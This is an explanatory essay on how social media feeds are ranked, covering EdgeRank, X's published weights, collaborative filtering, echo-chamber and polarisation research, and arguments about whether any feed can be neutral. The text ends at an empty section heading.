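# Algorithmic ranking and echo chambers: whether feeds were ever neutral, and what AI personalisation could change

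## What are echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarisation?

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views they already hold. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that automated personalisation creates without the person choosing it. Writers on politics and technology often use the terms interchangeably to express the fear that social media shows citizens only their own side and so pushes them apart. Political scientists call this growing division polarisation and measure several kinds of it, which do not always rise and fall together.

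Most of the argument concerns the feed, the list of posts or videos that a platform shows a user in an order it chooses. The software that selects and orders the items is called a ranking system. In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran Facebook's feed, divided its ranking process into four parts: the inventory of posts available to a user, the signals that might inform a decision about them, predictions of what the user will do (such as comment on a post or share it), and a relevance score for each post. Recorded actions such as comments, shares, likes and watching time are called engagement. The order matters because few people reach the end of the feed. In 2013, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*, the median Facebook user had about 1,500 potential stories waiting each day, and Facebook put about 300 of them into the feed.

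### How feeds came to be ranked

The simple alternative to algorithmic ranking is a reverse-chronological (or just "chronological") feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Facebook's News Feed began in 2006 as an algorithmic selection of friends' most interesting activity, although a common version of the history has platforms starting with chronological feeds and switching to ranking later. It became a purely real-time stream only in March 2009, as Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009) recounted. About seven months later, in October, an algorithm-based default was back, according to HuffPost's *Facebook News Feed Timeline*, and some users protested. Yet when Facebook began to put top stories first in September 2011, *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit* (Tonkelowitz, 2011) presented this as a break with a feed in which updates "slide down in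 chronological order", and likened the new version to a personal newspaper.

Twitter fits the familiar story better. In February 2016 it introduced an option that placed the "best" tweets from followed accounts above the ordinary feed (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Twitter’s New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional*). The company planned to make this the default within weeks but let users turn it off, according to Saudi Gazette's *What you need to know about Twitter’s algorithmic timeline*. By January 2023 the site had a recommended tab called "For You" and another called "Following", and after complaints it let web users return to whichever they had left open, Fortune (2023) reported. In November 2025 the platform, now called X, began using its AI system Grok to rank the "Following" tab too. Social Media Today quoted the owner, Elon Musk, as promising that a chronological version remained available.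 In February 2026 a PiunikaWeb writer could not find it on an Android phone (*X Following feed not in chronological order*, 2026).

Even a chronological feed includes posts that other people selected. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Twitter users before 2016 saw what the accounts they followed had written and reposted, and most people who ask for a chronological feed have this mixture in mind. The essay distinguishes three pure designs, all of which real platforms combine. In a subscription design, posts reach people who signed up for the author. In a network design, posts spread further as people repost them. In an algorithmic design, posts go to whoever the software predicts will engage, whether or not that person follows the author.

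### Three routes to the same one-sided feed

Those designs correspond closely to three causes of one-sided exposure: a user's own choice of sources, the make-up of the user's network, and automated ranking. These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control. Dana, a resident, opens an app and reads the first ten posts on the subject, and nine of them are in favour.

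Dana may have chosen to hear mostly one side. She supports rent control, followed the campaigners for it and muted the landlords' association, and her chronological feed reflects those choices.

Or she may never have chosen an account for its politics. She follows old classmates, neighbours and people from work. Most of them rent, most favour the measure, and they repost one another. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. It can fill a feed with one opinion even when nobody in the network intended that.

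Or Dana may follow as many opponents as supporters. That morning they posted fifty items in favour and fifty against. In past weeks she spent slightly longer on posts in favour, so the ranking system predicts she will engage more with those and places nine of them in her top ten.

If Dana now switches to a chronological feed, her top ten drifts back towards five and five only in the last of these versions. If she chose her sources, or if her friends all rent, it stays at about nine in ten. In practice, the causes also reinforce one another, because the ranking system learns from Dana's clicks and she can click only on what it has already shown her. For this reason, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of the computational research, that what a platform shows and what a user prefers are separate quantities, even though the same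 log of clicks reflects both.

Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose sources they agree with. It differs from selective avoidance, which is actively shunning sources they disagree with, and a person may well do the first without the second. The term "filter bubble" implies that ranking is the main cause, whereas "echo chamber" leaves the cause open. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 literature review, follows the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella in defining an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can magnify the messages inside it and insulate them from rebuttal. Insulation is the harder condition to meet. Even if Dana agrees with nine in ten of the posts she sees, she is not in an echo chamber if she also hears the landlords' case on the local television news. Data from one platform therefore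 cannot by themselves establish that anybody is in one.

Some researchers apply a less strict test. Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of an echo chamber. Some studies measure exposure, others the shape of the network or people's attitudes, and their conclusions about whether echo chambers exist depend heavily on which of these they measured.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

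The idea of personalised news is older than social media, and it was first presented as a benefit. In the chapter "Less Is More" of his book *Being Digital*, Negroponte (1995), a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a newspaper made for one reader. "The Daily Me" would put headline news next to items about acquaintances and places the reader was due to visit. He also pictured a software agent that would read every newswire and newspaper, follow every broadcast, and write a personal summary. He did not expect people to want this all the time, and thought that on a Sunday afternoon they might prefer "The Daily Us", with its surprises. He proposed giving readers a visible knob to turn personalisation up or down and a slider to move public affairs coverage politically from left to right.

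Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, warned about the Daily Me in his book *Republic.com* (2001). In *Democracy and the Internet*, an essay on the same themes, Sunstein (2001) argued that a democracy of very different people needs citizens to come across topics and opinions they did not select and to have some experiences in common. Newspapers and broadcasters, despite their faults, had supplied both. He predicted that as people gained the power to filter, shared reference points would dwindle, false beliefs would spread quickly inside separate communities, and like-minded groups would grow more extreme.

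The last prediction rests on a finding from social psychology called group polarisation: after talking together, members of a group tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, on a scale from zero to eight, a group whose median answer is six before discussion will usually settle on seven, and a group that starts at three will usually settle on two. If the members of each group talked only among themselves, the gap between the two groups would grow from three points to five. Individual members' views shift as well as the group's joint answer, according to Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*.

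Sunstein (2002), in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, gave three explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. First, people respond to arguments, and a group that leans one way will produce many arguments for that side and few against it. Second, people care how they look to others, so someone who thinks she supports gun control more strongly than most may shift her position when she finds herself among even stronger supporters. Third, agreement makes people more confident, and confidence makes their views more extreme. In experiments, people's opinions hardened merely because they were told that others shared them. On this account, filtering sorts people into like-minded groups, each group becomes more extreme, groups that began on opposite sides end up further apart, and society's common problems become harder to solve.

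The evidence for group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other, is fairly strong. Sunstein cited studies from more than a dozen countries, and Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* reported that the gap between the votes of Republican-appointed and Democratic-appointed judges was 10 per cent on mixed panels and 30 per cent on panels drawn from a single party. But the judges and the volunteers in the experiments deliberated, while a person scrolling through a feed may say nothing to anyone. That person can still see one-sided arguments and infer from a count of likes that others agree, but the wish to look good to the group has less influence. Sunstein's sources could not have shown in 2001 how much group polarisation occurs when people read a feed instead of holding a discussion.

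Sunstein wrote that social context can weaken or remove group polarisation, and that more extreme does not mean worse, since the antislavery and civil rights movements probably owed something to the same process. Separate spaces also give people who stay quiet in mixed company a chance to speak. Critics emphasised this benefit. In *Different Media*, a reply to Sunstein, Jacobs suggested that large portals should link to sites such as a joint web presence of African-American newspapers, so that discussion inside such enclaves could enrich the wider debate.

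In Sunstein's account, people mostly do the filtering themselves. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser argued that websites now did it for them, using "prediction engines" that inferred who each person was from past behaviour and predicted what that person would want next. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, names three differences between the filter bubble and a partisan newspaper or a golf channel. Each person is alone in the bubble, the bubble is invisible because the site does not disclose what it has inferred about the user, and nobody chooses to enter it in the way a viewer chooses to turn on Fox News. Pariser expected such filters to become harder and harder to avoid, because they were profitable, and to pull people apart by eroding the information they share.

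Sunstein's group polarisation needs a group, while Pariser's filter bubble can contain a single person, although Pariser is often read as updating Sunstein. People in separate bubbles might be ignorant of each other, or have nothing to talk about, without any of them becoming more extreme. An argument that ranking leads to extremism must also assume that the software shows many people much the same one-sided material, or that it steers them towards each other.

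### What polarisation means, and how to measure a change in it

Sunstein's group polarisation is a shift within one group, but in most research on social media, polarisation means a division between groups, usually the supporters of rival parties. Issue polarisation, also called ideological polarisation, is the distance between groups' positions on policy questions. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Partisanship is a person's attachment to a party, which American surveys record by asking people whether they think of themselves as Republicans, Democrats or independents, and how strongly. These do not always occur together. A person can loathe the other party while agreeing with much of its programme, or hold hard-line views on immigration while disliking both parties equally.

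Trends in polarisation differ by country and by type. The Reuters Institute review found that ideological polarisation had declined over the long run in many countries. In the United States, affective polarisation had clearly risen, but opinion on many issues had not moved much further apart on average, except among the most politically engaged. In Britain, one comparative study suggested, affective polarisation may have fallen since the 1980s. These differences are hard to explain by a single cause acting everywhere, such as the spread of the internet.

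Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a party, or its supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees, where 0 is very cold, 50 is neutral and 100 is very warm. A person who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. The gap can widen because she cools towards the other party or warms to her own, so careful studies report both ratings.

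Degrees cannot be compared with points on a five-point policy question, and researchers therefore convert results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average; in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. The effect of an experiment is then

effect size = (average in the group with the changed feed − average in the group with the usual feed) ÷ standard deviation.

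If the average gap is 50 degrees with the usual feed and 47.5 with a changed feed, and the standard deviation is 25, the effect is −0.1 standard deviations. That is enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution past about 4 per cent of the others. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect measured this way also depends on who took part. Among people whose answers differ less, with a standard deviation of 12.5, the same 2.5-degree drop would be an effect of −0.2.

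One experiment can easily find a large change in one outcome and none in another. A ranking system directly affects what people see, but their feelings about a party also reflect years of family, work and earlier elections. Suppose a new ranking cuts the like-minded content in people's feeds by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of exposure shifts party feeling by 0.05 standard deviations. The expected effect on feeling is then 0.025 standard deviations. By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 63 people in each group to detect the change in exposure, and about 25,000 in each to detect the change in feeling. A smaller study would probably report "no significant effect", which means that its data are compatible with zero effect. They may also be compatible with a modest effect, and the range of values a study leaves open is often more informative than whether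 its result was significant. A study can also report effects that don't exist. If it tests twenty outcomes at the customary 5 per cent threshold, it should expect about one false positive even if the ranking changed nothing.

### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

The fear about ranked feeds joins together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Ranking narrows what people see. To test this, researchers have to compare a ranked feed with what the same person would have seen otherwise, since a one-sided feed alone could be the work of choice or of friends.
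2. Narrowed exposure changes what people think or feel. This calls for experiments that alter the feed and then measure issue positions, party feeling and partisanship one by one.
3. The change is large enough to matter to a society. A shift too small to notice in one person might tip a close election or build up over years, or it might fade within weeks. Trends across whole populations bear on this too, and some of them are awkward for the theory: a Richmond Fed review of Sunstein's later book *#Republic* cites research by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that polarisation in the United States had grown fastest since 1996 among older people, the age group that used the internet least.

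## How does a ranking system decide what each person sees?

Each time someone opens a ranked feed, software picks a few dozen posts out of the millions it could show. Most large platforms follow roughly the steps Mosseri described for Facebook, from gathering an inventory of posts to giving each one a relevance score. They then filter the results and space them out. X offers the clearest view of this process because it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

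### From millions of posts to thirty-five

X's "For You" feed takes candidate posts from two sources, according to the description X (2026) published with its code in May. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search through everybody else's posts for those that best match the user's past activity. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

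For every post that remains, a neural network uses what the user has liked, replied to and shared before to estimate the probability that they will take each of fifteen actions. A formula combines these estimates into a score. Most of the actions, such as liking, replying or following the author, count towards a higher score, while blocking, muting, reporting and tapping "not interested" count towards a lower one. The system sorts the posts by score, and a last check removes spam, violence and deleted posts. In the August 2026 version, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one programmer's AI-assisted reading of the code. The other 15 are spares for posts that fail the last check.

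The spacing step exists partly because the network scores each post on its own. X designed it so that a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch, which lets the company store scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes. But ten near-identical posts can then each earn a high score. Dana, the city resident whose feed was nine-tenths in favour of rent control, could get all nine of those posts because each scored well separately. X does mark down repeated posts by the same author. The second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third about 44 per cent, and no post falls below 25 per cent. That rule would not change Dana's feed if nine different people had written the nine posts. The August code also penalises posts for being too similar to each other, but whether it would treat two arguments for rent control as similar depends on how it measures similarity.

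### From EdgeRank to predicted actions

Facebook's early formula was much simpler. At a developer conference in 2010, its engineers described a method called EdgeRank, in which an "edge" was anything a person did to an item, such as posting it, liking it or commenting on it. Each edge had three values: affinity (how much the viewer interacted with the person behind the edge), content weight (a comment counted for more than a like) and time decay (older edges counted for less). The item's score was the sum over all its edges:

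EdgeRank score = Σ (affinity × content weight × time decay).

Suppose a close friend posted a photograph six hours ago and a colleague commented on it an hour ago. With invented values, the friend's post contributes 0.8 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the colleague's comment contributes 0.3 × 4 × 0.9 = 1.08. The comment raises the photograph's total score to 3.08, which moves it back up the feed.

EdgeRank added up things that people had already done. Within a few years Facebook had moved to machine learning, and the large platforms now mostly rank by forecasts of what the viewer will do next. The general form is

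score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action).

X gives its formula in exactly this form, and a TikTok document that leaked in 2021 contained a similar one that used predicted likes and comments plus expected watching time. The probabilities differ for every pair of user and post, while the company chooses the weights and keeps them largely the same for everyone.

### One user, three posts, three orders

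For example, a user might have three new posts from accounts she follows: a friend's photograph from five hours ago, a politics account's insult about the other party from one hour ago, and a newspaper's report from ten minutes ago. The table gives invented probabilities for what she will do with each post, and the post's score under two sets of weights. The first set gives every action a weight of 1. The second uses three of the weights that Twitter published in 2023: 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 1 for a repost.

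| Post | Like | Reply | Repost | Score, equal weights | Score, 2023 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photograph | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| News report | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Insulting political post | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.40 |

For the insulting post, the last column comes from 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.03 = 1.40.

With equal weights, she sees the photograph first, then the news, then the insult. With the 2023 weights, she sees the insult first, then the photograph, then the news. A chronological feed would show her the news first, then the insult, then the photograph. A different post comes first each time, even though the posts and the predictions about her are the same.

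The score also reflects the chance that she will report the post. In Twitter's 2023 code, a report carried a weight of about −369, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. If the system estimated a 1 in 200 chance that she would report the insult, that would subtract 1.85 points and move the post from first place to last. The formula can therefore rank a post highly because it provokes angry replies and still push down one that provokes reports. An insult's ranking depends on how well the network can distinguish between the two reactions.

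X's ranking formula multiplies each action's weight by the chance that this viewer will take that action. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, it never counts the likes or reports a post has received. People therefore misread the weights in X's August 2026 code, −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, when they claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. A large weight also doesn't always mean that the company values an action highly, since rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. If people like one post in 20 and reply to one in 500, a reply needs 25 times the weight of a like to contribute as much to the average score.

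### Who sets the weights

The company chooses the weights in the scoring formula, usually by experiment. In an A/B test, engineers change the feed settings for a random sample of users, leave everyone else's alone, and compare the two groups after some days or weeks. If the sample does more of what the company wants, the company applies the change to everyone. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) reports a case from Pinterest in which an AI agent edited the internal parameters of the network that finds candidates for image search. In live A/B tests, users saved between 8.4 and 10.7 per cent more images from that source. These parameters are part of the prediction model, not weights in a scoring formula, but companies test changes to both in much the same way.

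An A/B test can only show that a change raised what the company chose to measure, and more saves or replies do not necessarily mean that users are better served. X found this with replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in a post quoted by 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts written to make them angry), because an angry reply led to more of the same. X responded by raising the value of replies to friends. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the code adds 15 points to the usual 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, making the weight four times as large.

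In the example of the three posts, that would be enough to put the photograph back on top. If we count only likes and replies, and assume that the friend follows her back, the photograph would score 0.5 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.04 = 0.95. The insult would score 0.52, or 0.39 if it came from a stranger, because X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75.

The settings also change often, so a finding about "the algorithm" needs a date. Mick, a user who logged the public code with AI help in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, traced the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 by December. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10 per cent, which looks like someone testing adjustments and watching the results. Facebook's 2018 change of weights is better known because the company announced it, but small unannounced changes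 are probably more typical.

### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes the company's engineers, who described three stages: fetching the best tweets from several sources, ranking them with a machine-learning model called the "heavy ranker", and applying filters. The ranking strongly favoured tweets that started conversations. In Social Media Today's list, the largest weight, 75, went to a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. A plain reply had a weight of 13.5, a visit to the author's profile followed by a like or reply counted for 12, and staying in the tweet's conversation for at least two minutes counted for 10. A retweet counted for 1 and a like for 0.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm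 Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

The code was hard to read, and early accounts of it conflict. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, valued a reply at 27 retweets, twice the later figure. Twitter had replaced the original table of weights, which may explain the difference. Another reader of the code, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, ranked replies lowest, listing a boost of 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply. Those numbers seem to belong to a cruder sorting of candidates before the heavy ranker scored them.

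Readers also found labels marking whether a tweet's author was Musk, a Republican or a Democrat. Some took them as proof of favouritism. Twitter said the labels were for counting how often each group's tweets appeared, and soon deleted them. The labels show that the company tracked these groups, but do not prove that it favoured any of them.

Twitter withheld what an outsider would need to reproduce anyone's feed. NYU's researchers noted that the trained model, important settings and all the user data were missing. The missing data was a serious gap because it contains the patterns of behaviour that decide what a person sees. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

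### What X published in 2026

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new code within seven days and update it monthly. X released a first version that month and a fuller one in May. The ranking model now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released earlier. The ranker uses the user's history to predict likes, replies and other actions, rather than evaluating each post's text as a chatbot might. A separate service sorts posts by topic and checks for spam and rule-breaking.

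X wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is a fact that engineers choose to feed into the model, such as how often a user has liked a given author's posts. A heuristic is a rule they write by hand. The 2023 system had hundreds of these features, and separate programs that grouped users into communities and estimated how close two users were. The new network learns which parts of a person's history are useful.

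Yet the hand-set rules that remain can change the order a good deal. People still chose the weights, and the May version still marked down authors who appeared repeatedly and adjusted the scores of posts from strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found five adjustments after the sum in the August version. The 0.75 multiplier, for example, applies to strangers' posts and to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows, but not to those accounts' original posts. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. X's claim fairly describes what goes into the predictions, but engineers still decide much of what happens to them afterwards.

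The old rules also had the advantage that people could read them. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged the January release less transparent than it might seem. In his reading, the earlier code had openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, whereas now a transformer controls the selection. If that model had learned to favour one kind of author, reading the code would not reveal it, because the preference would be stored in millions of numbers that X has not published.

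A further release on 13 August made the public code 10 to 15 times bigger and included the weights, which the May description had left as symbols, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began letting regular posters download a file showing whether its systems had labelled their account or posts. But it still held back the live trained model, the instructions it gives its content-checking AI and the code that assembles each user's history, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release. Outsiders can run a miniature two-layer model that X supplied in May as a three-gigabyte file, but they cannot use it to work out what a real user would have seen. They also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs, so researchers have to collect real feeds to find out what users see.

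### Learning taste from other people

A ranking system has to predict how a user will respond to posts that nobody she follows has written or shared. The classic method is collaborative filtering, which infers a person's taste from people who have behaved similarly. Suppose Ana and Ben have liked the same thirty posts about bread, cycling and local history, and Ana then likes a petition for rent control. The system raises its estimate of how likely Ben is to like the petition too. It can do this even if Ben has never interacted with a political post and the software hasn't analysed the petition's text.

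Large platforms give every user and every post a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of comparing users pair by pair. They adjust the lists until users match the posts they engaged with. To measure a match, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. If Ben's list is (0.9, 0.2) and the petition's is (0.7, 0.5), the match is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.73. A landlord's article at (0.1, 0.8) would score only 0.25, so the petition has a better chance of reaching him. X searches for strangers' posts this way, using one network to produce the user's list and another to produce each post's list. Real lists are far longer (the miniature model uses 256 numbers), and no engineer decides what each number stands for.

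A feed can therefore become politically one-sided without anyone at the company intending it. If people who share a party also tend to click on the same recipes, jokes and sports, some of the numbers will correlate with party. The same method can also show people posts from across party lines, because a cycling enthusiast may get a cycling post from someone who supports another party. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measurement, not just knowledge of the formula.

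### Feeds that do not depend on following

Collaborative filtering matters most on TikTok and the feeds that imitate it. In a feed built on followed accounts, the ranking system can reorder or omit posts, but the user's choice of accounts limits the selection. TikTok's main feed can draw on almost any public video, and following an account is only one signal among many, so a new user who follows nobody still gets an endless supply. The app also learns quickly, because one video fills the screen at a time and the user either stays or swipes away. On a page of text posts, it is often unclear whether the user read a post or scrolled past it.

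X's design now falls between the two. It ranks posts from strangers and followed accounts together, but it applies the 0.75 discount to strangers' posts and checks them more strictly. Following an author exempts that person's posts from 26 of the visibility rules, so X can show a post to the author's followers and withhold it from everyone else.

The design also affects what anyone can learn by turning the ranking off. Dana could compare her ranked feed with a chronological one, but someone who uses TikTok without following anybody has no such feed. A chronological list of every public video would be useless, and someone would have to choose any smaller selection.

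## Could any feed be neutral?

People who say that no feed can be neutral usually argue that people have limited attention, so nobody sees everything and a feed must use some order. They add that every order favours some posts over others, and that somebody picks the order, much as an editor picks what goes on a front page. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and the conclusion depends heavily on what "neutral" means.

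Attention is scarce for someone with 1,500 stories waiting each day, but less so for someone who follows twenty quiet accounts and reads to the end of the feed, because she sees every post whatever the order. Having too much to read was a problem before ranked feeds existed. Mike Masnick recalls in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) that people in the 2000s complained that RSS readers, which collected new items from the websites they followed, gave them too much to read, and that they were eager for software to filter it.

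Every order puts some posts first, but a random shuffle does so without favouring any particular kind. Someone still has to decide what to shuffle, and that decision can affect who is favoured even when the draw is random. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among the candidates, there is a one in three chance that a Democrat gets the interview. If it draws lots between the parties first, and then among the chosen party's candidates, that chance rises to one in two, and each Democrat is twice as likely to be picked as each Republican.

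Phillips-Brown, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, also gives the best argument for the last step, that the order must depend on somebody's values. He calls a system neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in its results. A search engine's aim is relevance, but relevance has several dimensions, such as how informative a page is and how well known the things it discusses are. A search for hurricanes might find a detailed page about an obscure storm and a short page about Katrina. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how to weigh detail against fame, so the designer has to decide on other grounds.

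The same difficulty arises when a system has several aims. An internal TikTok document listed four goals for its algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value", according to Fortune (2025). If a newcomer's video would please viewers slightly less but help the newcomer a lot, TikTok cannot decide from the list alone whether to show it.

Phillips-Brown accepts that the user's purpose sometimes settles the weights, but points out that a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no particular aspect in mind. This point is probably stronger for feeds than for search, because a person who opens a feed hasn't typed a question.

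He concludes only that outside values must decide the order when neither of two pages is more relevant overall. A search engine can still rank a plainly better page above a worse one. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that its search engine unfairly favoured its own shopping service, a bias Google could have avoided. A company therefore can't excuse a particular bias by saying that every ranking has some.

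The four steps show that people are responsible for the rule. But the word "editorial" also suggests that someone read the posts and judged them, and an engineer who sets the weight of a reply may have no opinion about any post.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who disagree about whether a feed is neutral are often talking about different properties:

- **Neutral intent:** nobody designed the ranking to help or hurt a political side.
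- **Equal treatment:** the same rule applies to every post and every author.
- **Equal outcome:** the ranking gives no political side more reach than another.
- **Mere carriage:** the company delivers what users send to the people who asked for it, and makes no selection of its own.

A feed can have some of these properties and lack others, as four invented examples show.

| Feed | Neutral intent | Equal treatment | Equal outcome | Mere carriage |
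|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest post first, followed accounts only | Yes | Yes | Only if both sides post equally often | Yes |
| Highest predicted replies first | Yes | Yes | Only if both sides provoke equal replies | No |
| Half the places reserved for each party | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| All links marked down, to hurt the party that shares more of them | No | Yes | No | No |

If one side's supporters post three times as often, a feed that applies the same rule to everyone will usually show three times as many of their posts. To show both sides equally, the company would have to rank the busier side's posts lower, which means treating the two sides differently. Equal treatment and equal outcomes usually conflict when the two sides behave differently, so a company's promise to be "neutral" is unclear unless it says which one it means.

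An unequal outcome may not be unfair. Phillips-Brown imagines a little-known small party. A search engine that weights fame heavily will rank the party's pages low, even if its designers never thought about politics. He thinks the party has a fair complaint, because the designers could have given fame less weight and served relevance just as well. A party whose pages are less relevant under any weighting would have no such complaint. He suspects that every weighting helps some political side, but leaves that for others to show. Measuring how much real feeds favour one side is a separate task.

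### Is newest-first a neutral baseline?

Critics of ranking often treat the chronological feed as what users would see if nobody interfered. It does have advantages as a point of comparison. Users can understand it, it needs no guesses about their tastes, and the company has no weights to adjust quietly. But "newest first" is also a rule, and it rewards frequent posting. If a user opens the app at a random moment, and accounts post evenly through the day, each account's expected share of the top of the feed is

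share = the account's posts per day ÷ posts per day from all followed accounts.

Suppose Dana, the city resident from the earlier examples, follows ten supporters of rent control who each post once a day and two opponents who each post ten times a day. Opponents write 20 of the 30 daily posts, so about two-thirds of her chronological feed is against rent control. If the app showed only the newest post from each account, opponents would write 2 of the 12 posts, or one-sixth. Both rules ignore opinions and treat every account alike, but the first gives Dana a feed mostly against rent control and the second gives her one mostly in favour.

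The chronological rule also gives campaigners and advertisers a reason to post more, because an extra post takes little effort and takes space from everyone else. Ranking can correct for this, as X does when it ranks repeated posts by one author lower. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore measures the difference between two rules, not how far ranking departs from neutrality. The comparison is still useful because people can choose a chronological feed on some platforms.

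### The case for the conduit

American policy has long treated telephone companies as conduits that must serve everyone without discrimination and are not liable for what callers say. Gillespie (2010), in *The politics of ‘platforms’*, argued that internet companies adopted the word "platform" partly to claim a similar position. A few months after Google agreed to buy YouTube in October 2006, the site's press releases began to call it a "distribution platform". The word suggests a raised, level surface open to everyone. It let YouTube offer ordinary users a place to speak, advertisers a place to sell and media companies a place to distribute their work, without drawing attention to conflicts between them. The word also helped YouTube tell lawmakers that it merely hosted videos and that users were responsible for them.

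Gillespie, a communication scholar then at Cornell University, contrasted this language with what YouTube did. The site had announced that it would use an algorithm to demote sexually suggestive or profane videos on pages such as "Most Viewed". Users would reasonably have assumed that those pages showed what other people watched. Gillespie later wrote in *Platforms Intervene* (2015) that "platforms pick and choose."

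Companies may have been sincere in calling themselves neutral, even though the word was useful to them. Phillips-Brown cites a Wired article, based on interviews with 51 Facebook employees, which found that belief in the company's neutrality was almost religious. The claim of neutrality could also be true despite its usefulness, and the case for it deserves an answer.

Defenders of engagement-based ranking can argue that it takes no account of viewpoint. In the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which concerned YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos, Justice Clarence Thomas asked whether an algorithm was neutral if it worked the same way for those videos as for pilaf recipes. Defenders can add that users supply the information the system acts on. Facebook's Will Cathcart said in 2016 that the company wanted to show people what interested them most and was "not interested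 in adding our point of view". Nobody at the company reads most posts before the software places them, so the company can hardly be judging each post's politics.

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann gave this view a moral basis in a 2010 essay on search engines, which Phillips-Brown quotes. He thought that helping people find what they want was a great social good, and that telling them what they should see was a serious intrusion on their autonomy. He argued that anyone who wants Google to steer users towards opposing views wants something other than neutrality. The same argument applies to feeds, where a company that rebalanced Dana's posts on rent control would be making a more openly political decision than one that followed her clicks.

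A telephone company connects callers to the numbers they dial, while a ranked feed often chooses who sees a post. Comparing feeds to telephone companies works fairly well for a chronological feed of followed accounts, but badly for TikTok, where an author has no particular recipients in mind and the software finds them.

Users' clicks don't settle how to rank posts either. The company has chosen engagement as the goal and decided how much each action counts. In the earlier example of three posts, changing those weights put a different post first, though the user hadn't changed. The company could have asked people which posts they were glad to have seen, or counted each minute spent reading against a post. It could also have decided to leave some subjects alone.

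The absence of a human reader is even weaker evidence that a feed is neutral. In the same Supreme Court hearing, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined an internet provider that worked with ISIS to build an algorithm for finding recruits. The algorithm could run without anyone at the provider reading a post, but it would not be neutral.

A rule that ignores viewpoint is harder to criticise, at least when the company first adopts it. It becomes easier to criticise once employees learn what it promotes, because keeping it is then a decision too.

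The conduit view is right that a ranked feed can be designed with neutral intent and treat everyone equally, but wrong that it merely carries what users send. Some defenders of the platforms accept the second point. Masnick, for example, opposes making companies liable for their recommendations because he considers a recommendation an opinion. A telephone line only carries what callers say, so his argument treats a feed as more than a conduit.

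### Decisions companies have made

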